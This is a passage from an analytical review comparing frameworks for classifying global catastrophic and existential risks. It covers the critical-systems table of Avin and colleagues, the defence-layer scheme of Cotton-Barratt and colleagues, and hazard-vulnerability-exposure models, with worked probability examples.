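The table's main result is that asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. Crops would fail in many countries at once, so these countries could not make up the shortfall by importing food from one another, and the darkness could outlast their food stores.

Dust and soot that block sunlight affect farming in much the same way, so the same alternative foods could help after all three disasters. Avin and colleagues cite *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2015 book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. Possible foods include mushrooms grown on dead wood, protein from bacteria that feed on methane, and sugar made from plant fibre. Seaweed is another candidate, although it still needs some light.

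A second table in the paper does the same for six ways of reducing risk: asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament, digital resilience, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. A cell is a darker green when more of these measures address it. The tables are most useful together, because a cell that is red in the first and grey in the second would be a serious weakness that none of the six measures addresses.

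Jehn concludes from the scheme that the food system is especially vulnerable to many global catastrophes. This seems right, but the same remedy may not work equally well in each of them. Growing bacteria on methane requires factories, gas and electricity. Most of the world might still have these after an eruption, but a nuclear war could destroy many of them, along with the trust countries need to share food. A mushroom farm might be less efficient but easier to run in those conditions.

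Disasters may also overlap. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global catastrophes, points out that COVID-19 reached many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia during one of their worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns and limits on workers' movement added to the locust damage, and together they strained food supplies more than either might have alone. The paper also warns that a very large tsunami could destroy ports vital to the food trade. New foods would be of limited use if nobody could transport them.

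The effects would also vary by region. Jehn, citing a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Avin's co-authors, notes that places such as Australia would remain fairly habitable even if a supervolcano cooled the Earth. This makes extinction less likely, but it would do little to help countries that depend on imported grain.

The table also contains no probabilities, so we cannot rank measures by counting the scenarios they address. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance this century is 1 in 100 for a nuclear war that blocks sunlight, 1 in 10,000 for a super-eruption and 1 in a million for a large impact, and that all three would be equally harmful. A food programme that halved the deaths in all three would look three times as useful in a count of letters as one that halved them only in nuclear war, but it would save only about 1% more lives in expectation.

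If the super-eruption were as likely as the war, the expected benefit would nearly double. Avin and colleagues claim only that alternative foods may deserve more attention than they first appear to. They do not use the result to argue against disarmament or asteroid deflection.

### Why the third dimension is missing

Avin and colleagues could in principle have added failures of prevention to the table, but they explain that this is difficult in practice because it would divide each scenario into much smaller ones. They again give the example of a pandemic, which can start because of poor veterinary surveillance or a laboratory release.

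A table of critical systems and spread mechanisms can't distinguish a natural pandemic from one caused by a laboratory release, because both attack the same organs and travel on the same planes. Avin and colleagues start from the cells for "natural pandemic" when they discuss the laboratory release. To tell the two apart, we would have to record what went wrong beforehand. For the release, this might be a careless technician, a laboratory with too few staff, a funder that rewards speed over safety, or a lack of international inspection. Each of these could be a separate entry, and several might apply at once.

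The omission is understandable, but the missing dimension is the most useful one for someone trying to stop a pandemic from starting. The table is more useful for deciding how to limit the damage once a disaster has begun. Avin and colleagues expect that a complete version would show failures common to many risks, such as poor communication about danger, just as the existing table shows the shared food problem.

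"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" proposes that experts on each system, mechanism and type of failure write short summaries of the evidence in their fields. Editors would combine these in a central repository and update it as knowledge changed. The 2024 reprint still leaves the third dimension, failed prevention, for future work.

### Looking for unknown risks

Researchers can use the scheme to look for disasters that nobody has thought of yet, by taking an unfamiliar combination of system and mechanism and asking whether any event could produce it. For example, the fish virus isn't named among the eight scenarios, but we can identify it by combining an ecological system, a biological replicator and ocean currents.

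There are many combinations to try. With seven groups of systems, three groups of mechanisms and four levels of failure, a scenario that involves exactly one of each can take 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 forms. But a scenario may involve several of each. The number of possible combinations is then

(2<sup>7</sup> − 1) × (2<sup>3</sup> − 1) × (2<sup>4</sup> − 1) = 127 × 7 × 15 = 13,335

and that is before we divide the groups into individual systems and mechanisms. Most of the combinations are probably impossible or harmless, and the scheme gives no quick way to pick out the rest. A grey cell could mean that the system is safe from that kind of spread, or that nobody has yet imagined how it could fail.

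Avin and colleagues concede that even an exhaustive search would not guarantee against "black swans", extreme events that nobody expected. One reason is that the search can only recombine categories already in the scheme. For example, someone working through the categories might miss a chain reaction in orbit, in which debris from colliding satellites destroys more satellites. The debris multiplies, but it isn't a biological, digital or cultural replicator.

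Experts can find such cases by other means. Jehn took part in a 2024 exercise in which 32 scientists suggested 96 global issues they thought people were overlooking, then narrowed them down to 15. The 15 included orbital collisions and termination shock. Avin and colleagues had already included termination shock in their table, and they recommend this kind of horizon scanning to keep the scheme up to date.

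### Limits of the scheme and its later use

One weakness is in the definition of a critical system. A system fails when something disturbs it "beyond a certain limit", but the scheme does not give the limit for most systems. We can't tell whether losing a tenth of the world's harvest for one year would be enough, or whether it would take half the harvest for five years. Avin and colleagues hope that specialists will eventually set safe limits for each system, as research on planetary boundaries has tried to do for parts of the natural world.

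The systems also overlap. Avin and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that ocean acidity is closely connected with the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. A single change in the oceans could therefore affect several rows of the table and look like separate problems. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, argues that any categorisation of these risks will be at least partly arbitrary. This table is too, but that does less harm if people use it to generate questions than if they use it to count dangers.

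Some existential catastrophes have no obvious place in the scheme. A world government that took power peacefully and could never be removed might keep farms, hospitals and power stations running. Ord would call this an unrecoverable dystopia, but no system that people need for survival would have failed. None of the eight scenarios is like this. In return for this gap, the scheme avoids most of the arguments about humanity's "potential".

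The scheme has been most influential at CSER, where it provided a framework for much of the centre's research, including later work on climate change. Sundaram and Mani, who also work there, describe several other studies that take a similar approach. In 2021 Russell Blong traced how sea level rise, a large eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm could each lead to a global catastrophe through a mixture of physical, economic and cultural effects.

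In another 2021 study, Mani and colleagues argued that an eruption near shipping lanes, submarine cables or other essential infrastructure could cause a global disaster without being a super-eruption. The damage would spread through trade and communications, and alternative foods that can be produced with little sunlight would do little to repair either.

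## Classification by origin, scaling and final stage

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks by how people could stop them. It divides the process that leads to extinction into three phases and examines, for each phase, what usually stops a harmful process and how a risk might get past that defence. This classification separates a natural pandemic from a laboratory leak, which call for different kinds of prevention but occupy the same cells in Avin and colleagues' table.

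Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three defence layers to explain why most harmful processes never come close to ending humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and some of it happens without planning, since people tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, because people may cooperate to limit a harm once they recognise it. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, since people live all over the planet and some go months without outside contact or have several years' food in store.

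Some of these words have other meanings elsewhere. The UN's disaster office uses "response" for emergency help during and just after a disaster, but here it includes measures people take in advance to limit the damage. "Resilience" here means only the ability of humanity as a whole to recover and survive in the long term. A global catastrophe is one that might threaten the future of civilisation, whatever the number of deaths.

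An earlier model by Tonn and Stiefel, which Sundaram and Mani describe, also has three phases. First, a trigger causes a rapid fall in population. Civilisation and its technology then collapse. In the last phase, the "End-Game", the remaining survivors fail to adapt and die in natural disasters. These phases measure how far humanity has declined, whereas those in the defence-layer scheme correspond to defences, so that scheme can also cover a risk that kills everyone without a separate stage of collapse.

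### Seven origins

A risk's origin determines how it gets past prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort origins into seven classes by how many people it takes to cause the harm and what those people know and intend.

A risk is natural if no people are involved. Otherwise, it is classified by whether causing it takes a few people or many, with the boundary somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million. The exact boundary rarely matters, because most plausible risks seem to be far from it. An individual, a company or a military unit could cause some of them, while others would take the population of a major power or even the whole world.

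Human-caused harms can be unforeseen, foreseen but unintended, or intended. The fourth combination of knowledge and intention, intended but unforeseen, is left out because people can hardly intend a harm without knowing that it is possible. Combining these three states of mind with two sizes of group gives six classes of human-caused risk, and natural risks make a seventh.

| Origin | People involved | The harm is | Example | Possible prevention |
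|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | Outside human control | A large asteroid strikes | Look for hazards and learn to avert them |
| Unseen | Few | Unforeseen | A physics experiment has an unknown danger | Cautious rules for new kinds of research |
| Accident | Few | Foreseen but unintended | An engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Failsafe systems, insurance or a safer technology |
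| Malicious | Few | Intended | Terrorists try to do worldwide damage | Combat extremism and restrict dangerous information |
| Latent | Many | Unforeseen | A widely used material turns out to be toxic | Scan for new risks and pass warnings to decision-makers |
| Commons | Many | Foreseen but unintended | Countries fail to act together on global warming | Build institutions for cooperation |
| Conflict | Many | Intended | Countries fight a world war | Build institutions for cooperation |

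"Intended" refers to harm, not to extinction. If terrorists release a virus to kill a million people and it kills everyone, the risk is still malicious. In most wars, the harm is a means to some other goal. Wars also resemble commons risks, because the two sides often fail to reach a solution that would be better for everybody.

The people who create a risk are often best placed to prevent it. Blaming them gives them a reason to be careful, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it also gives them a reason to hide what they know. Other people can usually do something too, but they may not act, for the same reason that commons risks persist. For instance, every country would benefit from a system to deflect asteroids, so each may wait for another to pay for it.

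### When knowledge changes the class

The origin class depends on what people know, so a risk can change class without changing physically. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of asbestos, which people used widely before they knew it caused health problems. Asbestos never threatened humanity with extinction, but its effects appeared so late that the harm stayed latent while its use spread. If people learn of the damage and carry on anyway, the risk moves from the latent class to the commons class.

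In the defence-layer scheme, a latent risk may already be doing damage that nobody has recognised. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on catastrophic climate change, uses the term differently, for a risk that is dormant under some conditions and active under others.

It is hard to say when asbestos changed class. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported in 1898 that the particles were sharp and jagged and that the dust had proved injurious. A hundred years later, the British government decided to ban white asbestos. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that people had badly missed opportunities to discover and prevent the disease. But according to *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 British regulations, there was no compelling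 medical evidence until the late 1920s, and earlier dates rely on hindsight.

We must also decide whose knowledge counts. In a note on unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focus on the people performing the activity. If those people are largely unaware of the danger, the risk has many of the features of an unseen one, even if others know about it. By the same standard, asbestos remained a latent risk for a builder who had never heard of Deane's report, but not for a manufacturer who had read it. The scheme has no class for harms that a few informed people allow many uninformed people to cause. The obvious remedy for such harms is disclosure, rather than new research or an international agreement.

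This dependence on knowledge helps people decide what to do next. While a harm is latent, they need research and early warnings, and once they understand it, they need a way to agree to stop it. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974.

The same dependence makes the classes unreliable for counting risks. Researchers can list only dangers that somebody has foreseen, so a list with few unseen or latent risks is poor evidence that such risks are rare. A rise in the number of commons risks might also reflect better science rather than worse cooperation.

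### Large, leverage and cascading risks

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify how a risk scales up by looking at the damage when people could first react to it. If the damage is already enormous, the risk is large. If the damage is small at first but grows enormously in one step or a few, the risk is a leverage risk. If it grows through many moderate steps, the risk is cascading.

Suppose a disaster harms 1,000 people at first and eventually a billion, a millionfold increase. A leverage risk could grow that much in a single step. A cascading risk that doubled at each step would take about 20 steps, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. Each step is another chance to intervene, and intervening early prevents far more harm. Stopping the disaster after 10 doublings, for example, would limit the harm to about a million people.

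Leverage can exist in nature, for example if the loss of one key species makes an ecosystem collapse. It seems more common in technological and social systems built to concentrate power or control. A few people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war, and an attack on a weak point in global infrastructure could do damage far from the target. Leverage leaves few opportunities to respond, but blocking even one step could prevent most of the harm, so it makes sense to identify the leverage points in advance and concentrate on them.

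Cascading risks usually spread without anyone intending it, although escalating wars are an important exception. They leave more time for a response, but people may not use that time well. Poor communication or a loss of trust can make cooperation harder. People may not notice the danger at first, as with a disease that has a long incubation period. The damage may also spread too fast for anyone to act, or so slowly that people leave it to later generations.

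Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping plans and equipment ready, and making sure that the disaster can't disable the response. For example, the only copy of the plan for a power cut shouldn't be on a computer.

### Five final stages

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the final stage the endgame. Here they distinguish direct risks, which kill everyone, from indirect risks, which leave survivors who cannot last as a species.

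A direct risk must reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter. A ubiquity risk does so because it is present everywhere people could plausibly live. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from space, might be one if it struck the whole planet. A vector risk reaches everyone because people carry it, as they might carry an infection. An agency risk reaches everyone because a person or machine is deliberately trying to reach them, and may anticipate how people will try to survive. A catastrophe might also reach everyone by chance, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set this possibility aside as too unlikely.

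Indirect risks are either habitat risks or capability risks. A habitat risk damages the environment until it can no longer easily support human life. For example, pollution might permanently reduce birth rates below replacement level. A capability risk removes an ability that society needs in the long run. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, the survivors might eventually die in a disaster that a more advanced society could have avoided. The likelihood of such a permanent loss is an open question, and it affects how much effort should go into resilience.

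The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. If a catastrophe killed 99.9999% of today's population, about 8,000 people would be left. The risk would technically be indirect, since humanity would go extinct only if those survivors failed to recover. But anything that killed so many people would need a way of reaching almost everyone, so we would also have to study it as a direct risk.

The final stage affects which protections are useful. Settlements on other planets might one day protect humanity from risks that now count as ubiquity risks. Isolated, self-sufficient shelters could help against vector and habitat risks. However, Nick Beckstead has argued that additional shelters would make only a limited difference because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

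The three layers have fifteen classes in total, and each risk belongs to one class at each layer. An asteroid that causes an impact winter is a natural risk because people do not cause the impact, a large risk because its effects are global before anyone can respond to smaller ones, and a habitat risk because the dust prevents crops from growing for many years. Astronomers might see the asteroid coming, but the scheme treats this as an aid to prevention and advance mitigation because no damage has yet occurred.

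The label "habitat" applies only if the survivors die because they can't grow food. If they restored their farms but permanently lost other abilities they needed, the same impact would be a capability risk. The scheme therefore classifies pathways rather than triggering events. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify an engineered pandemic, an AI agent that kills humans, and two nuclear wars that differ in both origin and final stage.

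### Multiplying the layers

For a particular risk, let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. The probability that the risk causes extinction is then

p = c × g × e

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.05. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The table shows what happens if we improve only one layer.

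| Layer | Starting probability | p if we halve it | p if we cut it by 0.01 | Reduction in p from the cut of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Response (*g*) | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.00095 | 0.00005 |
| Resilience (*e*) | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

Halving any of the three factors halves p. Subtracting 0.01 from a factor reduces p by a fifth if the factor is *e*, a tenth if it is *c* and a twentieth if it is *g*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times we could halve each factor rather than how many percentage points we could take off it.

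The formula also shows that a risk is most worrying when it has a realistic chance of getting past all three layers. But the most worrying risk is not always the best one to work on, because it may take the most resources to reduce.

### Splitting a budget

Making *n* halvings in total reduces p from 0.001 to 0.001 / 2<sup>n</sup>, whichever layers they are in. The best plan for a single risk therefore gives the most halvings for the money. People usually take the cheapest measures first, so each further halving in the same layer tends to cost more.

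Suppose the first halving costs £1 billion in prevention, £2 billion in response and £4 billion in resilience, and that a second halving in any layer costs five times as much as its first. With £1 billion, we should spend everything on prevention. With £7 billion, we could halve all three factors once, which would reduce p to 0.000125. Spending the £7 billion on prevention alone would pay for only two halvings and reduce p to 0.00025.

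This is the argument for defence in depth, which means putting substantial resources into all three layers. It applies only if the budget is large enough. With a smaller budget, it may be better to concentrate on one layer, because the money would run out before the others became equally good value.

Halving a factor close to 1 may be much harder than halving a small probability. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe is very likely to be global, so *g* is close to 1 and there may be little we can do to lower it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food production.

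This exception is a rule of thumb about costs and does not follow from the formula. A factor might be close to 1 because nothing can reduce it, or because nobody has tried. For example, if the world had no food stores, the first ones might be cheap and very effective.

The asteroid example also depends on where we draw the boundary between layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list secure food production under resilience, but they count measures that limit damage as part of response, even those taken in advance. A food programme that kept most of the world alive after an impact could therefore reduce *g* as well as *e*.

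### Limits of the formula

The scheme covers only extinction, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, the probability of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If 5% of these catastrophes ended in extinction and another 10% ended in a permanent collapse that some people survived, the probability of extinction would be 0.001, but that of an existential catastrophe would be 0.003. We could replace *e* with a broader probability to include the collapses, but that would still leave out a bloodless and permanent dictatorship, which might never involve a global catastrophe of the kind that *g* measures.

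Capability risks also fit the formula badly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define *p* as the probability of extinction within a given period, such as the years to 2100. They also say that a capability risk might take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction, so *p* would leave out almost all of this risk if the period ended in 2100. One solution is to apply the deadline to the start of the catastrophe and let *e* include extinctions that happen later.

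The formula is easiest to use when the stages happen in order. Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe a similar sequence for AI, note that some steps may happen at the same time and that a pathway may start at a later step. A permanent outcome may also occur during a catastrophe rather than after it. We can keep the formula by assigning a probability of 1 to any stage that happens automatically, but it is then less useful for deciding when to intervene. If the birth rate fell slowly all over the world, for instance, there might be no clear point at which a catastrophe began or became global.

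The three factors may also depend on one another. The formula allows for this because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous layer has failed. It gives the wrong answer if we estimate each layer's chance of failure as though the others had worked.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the error could be. They imagine ten techniques for making AI safe, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with a single technique.

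The Fukushima accident shows how several protections can fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* reports that three reactors melted down after the plant lost its electrical power, cooling and instruments. Flooding also disabled systems the operators needed to monitor the reactors.

Halving one factor halves the probability of extinction only if the other two stay the same, and an improvement to one layer can change the probabilities at the next. Suppose the invented numbers above describe asteroid impacts, and half of the catastrophes come from smaller asteroids that could not cause extinction. A deflection system that stopped only those smaller asteroids would halve *c*, from 0.1 to 0.05. But the remaining impacts would be more dangerous on average, so g × e would double from 0.01 to 0.02, and the probability of extinction would remain 0.001.

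Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have not modelled interactions between layers or between risks. They note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment, but might also make it harder for terrorists to operate. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway at an airport congested with traffic diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

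Two global catastrophes in quick succession might likewise cause extinction even if neither would alone. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* also lists simultaneous events and chains of events as ways a catastrophe could happen. If we calculated p for each risk in isolation and added the results, we would miss these combinations. We would also miss the effect of conditions that weaken several defences at once, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call risk factors.

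Some interactions are helpful. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when extinction threatens. Other interactions require compromises. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, finds that no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe, and that many helpful features, such as isolation, self-sufficiency and decentralisation, conflict with one another. A measure that reduces *e* for one risk might therefore leave it unchanged, or even increase it, for another.

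### Different questions from Avin and colleagues

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues study extinction, so they ask how a risk reaches everyone. Avin and colleagues don't need to ask this because their scheme also covers catastrophes that many people survive.

Under their scheme, a government preparing for an asteroid impact would focus on the food system. If it instead classified the impact as natural, large and habitat, it would focus on deflection and resilience, because there will be little chance to contain the damage afterwards. But the "habitat" label does not identify the food system, and it also covers a fall in fertility.

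The defence-layer scheme can identify a laboratory leak as an accident, but it does not record why the laboratory was understaffed or why a government ignored a warning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that a good policy may fail because nobody carries it out, and credit Avin and colleagues' classification of failures with addressing that problem.

The level of detail also reflects what each group wants to find. Avin and colleagues list 45 critical systems, partly as an index of the experts a government would need if a new risk appeared. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ignore the particular system to look for measures against whole classes of risk. For example, restricting access to dangerous information might prevent many malicious attacks, whichever system the attackers planned to target.

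## Classification by vulnerability, exposure and amplification

The defence-layer scheme follows one risk at a time from its origin to human extinction. Liu and colleagues write from the standpoint of law and policy. They think the field should pay more attention to the society that the risk strikes. Equally strong earthquakes can kill very different numbers of people, depending on where people live and how they build. Liu and colleagues argue that the same is true of humanity as a whole, and that a fragile enough civilisation could collapse after a shock that nobody would list as an existential risk.

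### The case against "event-focus"

Liu and colleagues mostly accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, but they criticize how the field treats the pathways to those outcomes. They say the field has an "event-focus", because its researchers count something as an existential risk only if it is a discrete event that would end humanity fairly directly and fairly soon. In their view, researchers then treat slower or less direct routes as lesser catastrophes or as part of the background.

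Their main example is the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which they describe as a collection of hazards. This is good evidence of a habit, but there are exceptions. Some of Bostrom's crunches and whimpers could take centuries, and the risks other authors list most often include climate change and ecosystem collapse. The criticism applies much better to lists of causes than to outcome schemes.

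Liu and colleagues use "existential hazard" to mean an existential risk that has materialised. They claim that such a hazard is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome.

Very few hazards are literally sufficient to cause extinction. Vacuum decay might be one, since this hypothetical change in the laws of physics would kill everyone however well they had prepared. Liu and colleagues describe nuclear war and pandemics as possible "one-hit-KO" risks, but these would cause extinction only if the response failed and the survivors could not recover. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that there is only a small set of enormous hazards for which vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. That means most hazards on the usual lists also depend on vulnerability, which supports their case more than the claim about sufficiency does.

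They need only one other possible route to show that an existential hazard isn't necessary, and they look for it in histories of collapse. The historian Niall Ferguson compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that a single extra grain can bring down. The writer Ronald Wright argues that civilisations often fall suddenly because an ordinary bad year can ruin them once they demand everything their environment can supply.

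Those civilisations were regional, and their collapse left many people alive elsewhere. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate civilisations have merged, so the same causes could bring them all down together. A global collapse could therefore happen without a spectacular hazard, but we can't infer from this how likely one is. A connected world can also send food and doctors to a region in trouble, help that isolated civilisations lacked.

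They conclude that blocking the known hazards might do little to reduce the total risk. This follows only if the other routes carry much of that risk, as they would in a system that many small shocks could destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 unrelated shocks each have a 10% chance of causing a global collapse this century. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

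Preventing one of the shocks would reduce the probability of collapse only to about 86%. Making the system more robust, so that each shock had a 5% chance of causing collapse, would reduce it to about 64%. But if nearly all the danger came from a single hazard, preventing that hazard would be better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the indirect routes may be more probable than the direct ones, but they do not estimate either probability.

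They also worry that success against known hazards could do harm. Policymakers might adopt a simple technical fix and feel safe enough to ignore everything else. Some fixes also have dangerous side effects. AI-assisted surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear forces whose secrecy keeps deterrence stable. These are good reasons to check a measure for side effects, but weaker evidence that work on known hazards leaves us worse off overall, since a country that prepares for pandemics may also get better at handling other emergencies.

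### Hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues take their formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their summary, a hazard is what kills us, a vulnerability is how we die, and exposure is where the two meet.

Suppose a new disease attacks wheat. The disease is the hazard. If farmers in the main exporting countries all grow a few similar varieties, that is a vulnerability, and the people who depend on their wheat are exposed. If the farmers grew many different varieties, the same disease might cause only a regional shortage.

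For some local disasters, each factor in the formula has a unit or a scale, so the formula can be used to calculate a figure. If a flood has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would destroy a quarter of the value of the £200 million of property in its path, the expected loss is 0.01 × £200 million × 0.25 = £500,000 a year.

Liu and colleagues say in a note that their version is not a mathematically valid equation. Humanity's vulnerability has no scale, and a single scale is hardly possible, since a grain store protects people from famine but not from a virus. The factors also affect one another, because people who expect a hazard may move away or build differently. In the defence-layer formula, the factors are probabilities, so their product has a definite meaning. Here the multiplication signs mean little more than that all three factors contribute and that removing any one would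 remove the risk.

The chapter uses the formula mainly to show that the word "existential" can describe vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards. Researchers usually apply it to the hazard. Liu and colleagues propose that an ordinary hazard could also lead to an existential outcome if it met an existential vulnerability or exposure. Some hazard is still necessary, since even a very fragile system needs a trigger, but it could be a series of minor events that nobody notices.

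### Four classes of weakness

Liu and colleagues divide both vulnerability and exposure into four classes. Ontological vulnerability and exposure come simply from being human and living where and when we do. The other three classes of vulnerability correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Class | Source of the vulnerability | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
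|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Existence | People need a constant supply of air, water and food | People live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive | Omission | No country has deployed an asteroid defence system | Fishing fleets take more fish than the sea can replace |
| Active | Negligence | Computers all over the world contain chips with the same security flaw | People clear forests for farms and cities |
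| Intentional | Intention | Spy agencies keep quiet about software flaws so that they can use them | States keep nuclear weapons for deterrence |

They divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. A lack of public money for alternative foods is an institutional vulnerability, and greetings that involve touching, which help diseases spread, are a cultural one.

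The defence-layer scheme classes an asteroid impact as a natural risk. Liu and colleagues add that the lack of a defence system is an omission by people who could have acted. Their classes also cover weaknesses that people have chosen. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent billions on rebuilding the city, even though it remained unsafe with better defences. People have respectable reasons to live in dangerous places, including their history, culture and work. Reducing an intentional exposure requires dealing with those reasons, and more information about the hazard may not be enough.

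According to Liu and colleagues, law and policy have more to offer further down the table. The first row clearly fits this pattern, since no law can remove the need to breathe. The claim is more doubtful at the bottom. Governments that keep nuclear weapons on purpose may resist any rule against them, whereas an asteroid defence system might need little more than money and a few willing space agencies.

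Some cases are hard to place. Liu and colleagues admit that passive and active vulnerability are hard to tell apart. They put misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, among intentional vulnerabilities, although most people who worry about it expect it to arise by accident. Ontological exposure covers dangers beyond our present technology, so an invention can move a danger into another class, much as new knowledge moved asbestos in the defence-layer scheme.

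### A ball in a valley

Exposure is hard to separate from vulnerability on a global scale. An earthquake harms people who are close to it, so we can say fairly clearly who is exposed. An epidemic may start in one town, but air travel can then expose the whole world. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes in vulnerability anything about a system that turns local exposure into global exposure. This avoids the overlap, but it puts different kinds of protection in the same category. A remote island and a country with excellent hospitals might both count as less vulnerable to an epidemic, the island because the disease is less likely to reach it and the country because it can treat people who fall ill.

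Their framework has four parts: hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Vulnerability exists before a hazard strikes, while amplification happens afterwards and makes the total damage far greater than the direct impact. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the delays cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The wheat disease could have a similar effect if governments responded to the shortage by banning exports, because prices would probably rise further and more governments might impose bans.

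Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the global system as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the side, but stabilising feedbacks bring it back. For instance, when wheat becomes expensive, farmers plant more of it. A larger shock may push the ball over a ridge. Destabilising feedbacks, such as the spread of export bans, then carry it into another valley, which represents a global catastrophe.

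If the ball needs a push of strength 10 to get over the ridge and the wheat disease has a strength of 6, the ball rolls back. But if years of growing dependence on a few suppliers have lowered the ridge so that a push of 5 is enough, the same disease causes a catastrophe. A push of 50 would send the ball into the same valley, so the size of the hazard is a poor guide to the size of the disaster in a system like this.

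Vulnerability affects the height of the ridge, the steepness of the slope beyond it and how bad life is in the second valley. Food stores would raise the ridge, and an agreement not to ban exports would make the far slope gentler. Spare seed and simple tools would make life in the second valley less terrible.

Arnscheidt and colleagues call the picture vastly oversimplified. The real world can change in far more than one direction, and damage can also grow without any ridge, as when two hazards strike together and do more harm than they would separately. In practice, we also might not find out how high the ridge was until the ball had crossed it.

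### Why the ridge may be getting lower

Arnscheidt and colleagues think humanity has been growing more vulnerable because the world has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on advanced technology. The number of airline passengers rose from 2 billion a year to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019. The world relies on a few species of grain, which a few companies and countries dominate. Most people could not survive without modern fertilisers, machinery and high-yield crops.

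All three trends also protect people from smaller shocks. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If we tie them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

Suppose each loose ladder has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in a given year. On average one ladder falls each year, and the chance that all 100 fall in the same year is 1 in 10<sup>200</sup>, which is practically zero. Now suppose that, once tied, the whole row has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year. The average drops to one ladder every hundred years, but the chance of losing every ladder rises to 1 in 10,000. A government that looked only at average losses would therefore see tying the ladders together as a large improvement.

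The example shows how connection could make ordinary disasters rarer and global ones more likely. Whether it has done so is harder to establish, because figures for air travel and trade measure only how connected the world is, and nobody has measured how much that connection has changed the chance of a global disaster.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also ask who creates these dangers. They report that responsibility for some hazards is concentrated: 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of the carbon dioxide emitted so far, and nine states have nuclear weapons. Vulnerability usually comes from decisions spread across many more actors. For example, a company gains at once by buying from the cheapest supplier, but the loss of a spare supplier affects everyone later. A treaty among nine states could in principle address nuclear weapons, but reducing the vulnerability created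 by millions of purchasing decisions requires other measures, such as public spending on backup systems.

The last part of the framework is latent risk, which *Climate Endgame* defines as risk that is dormant until conditions change. For example, as farming becomes more mechanised, people lose older skills and equipment. This loss may do very little harm while the machines work, but it could be fatal after a collapse.

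Arnscheidt and colleagues use latent risk to explain how a collapse could lead to extinction. Without industrial farming, Earth could support far fewer people, and they might be scattered in isolated groups. A group that became too small to cooperate effectively could keep shrinking until it died out, even if it had enough genetic diversity to survive. They acknowledge that any reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative. They also say that latent risk could be described as hazards and vulnerabilities interacting over time, which makes it more a useful reminder than a separate kind of cause.

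### Crises that combine

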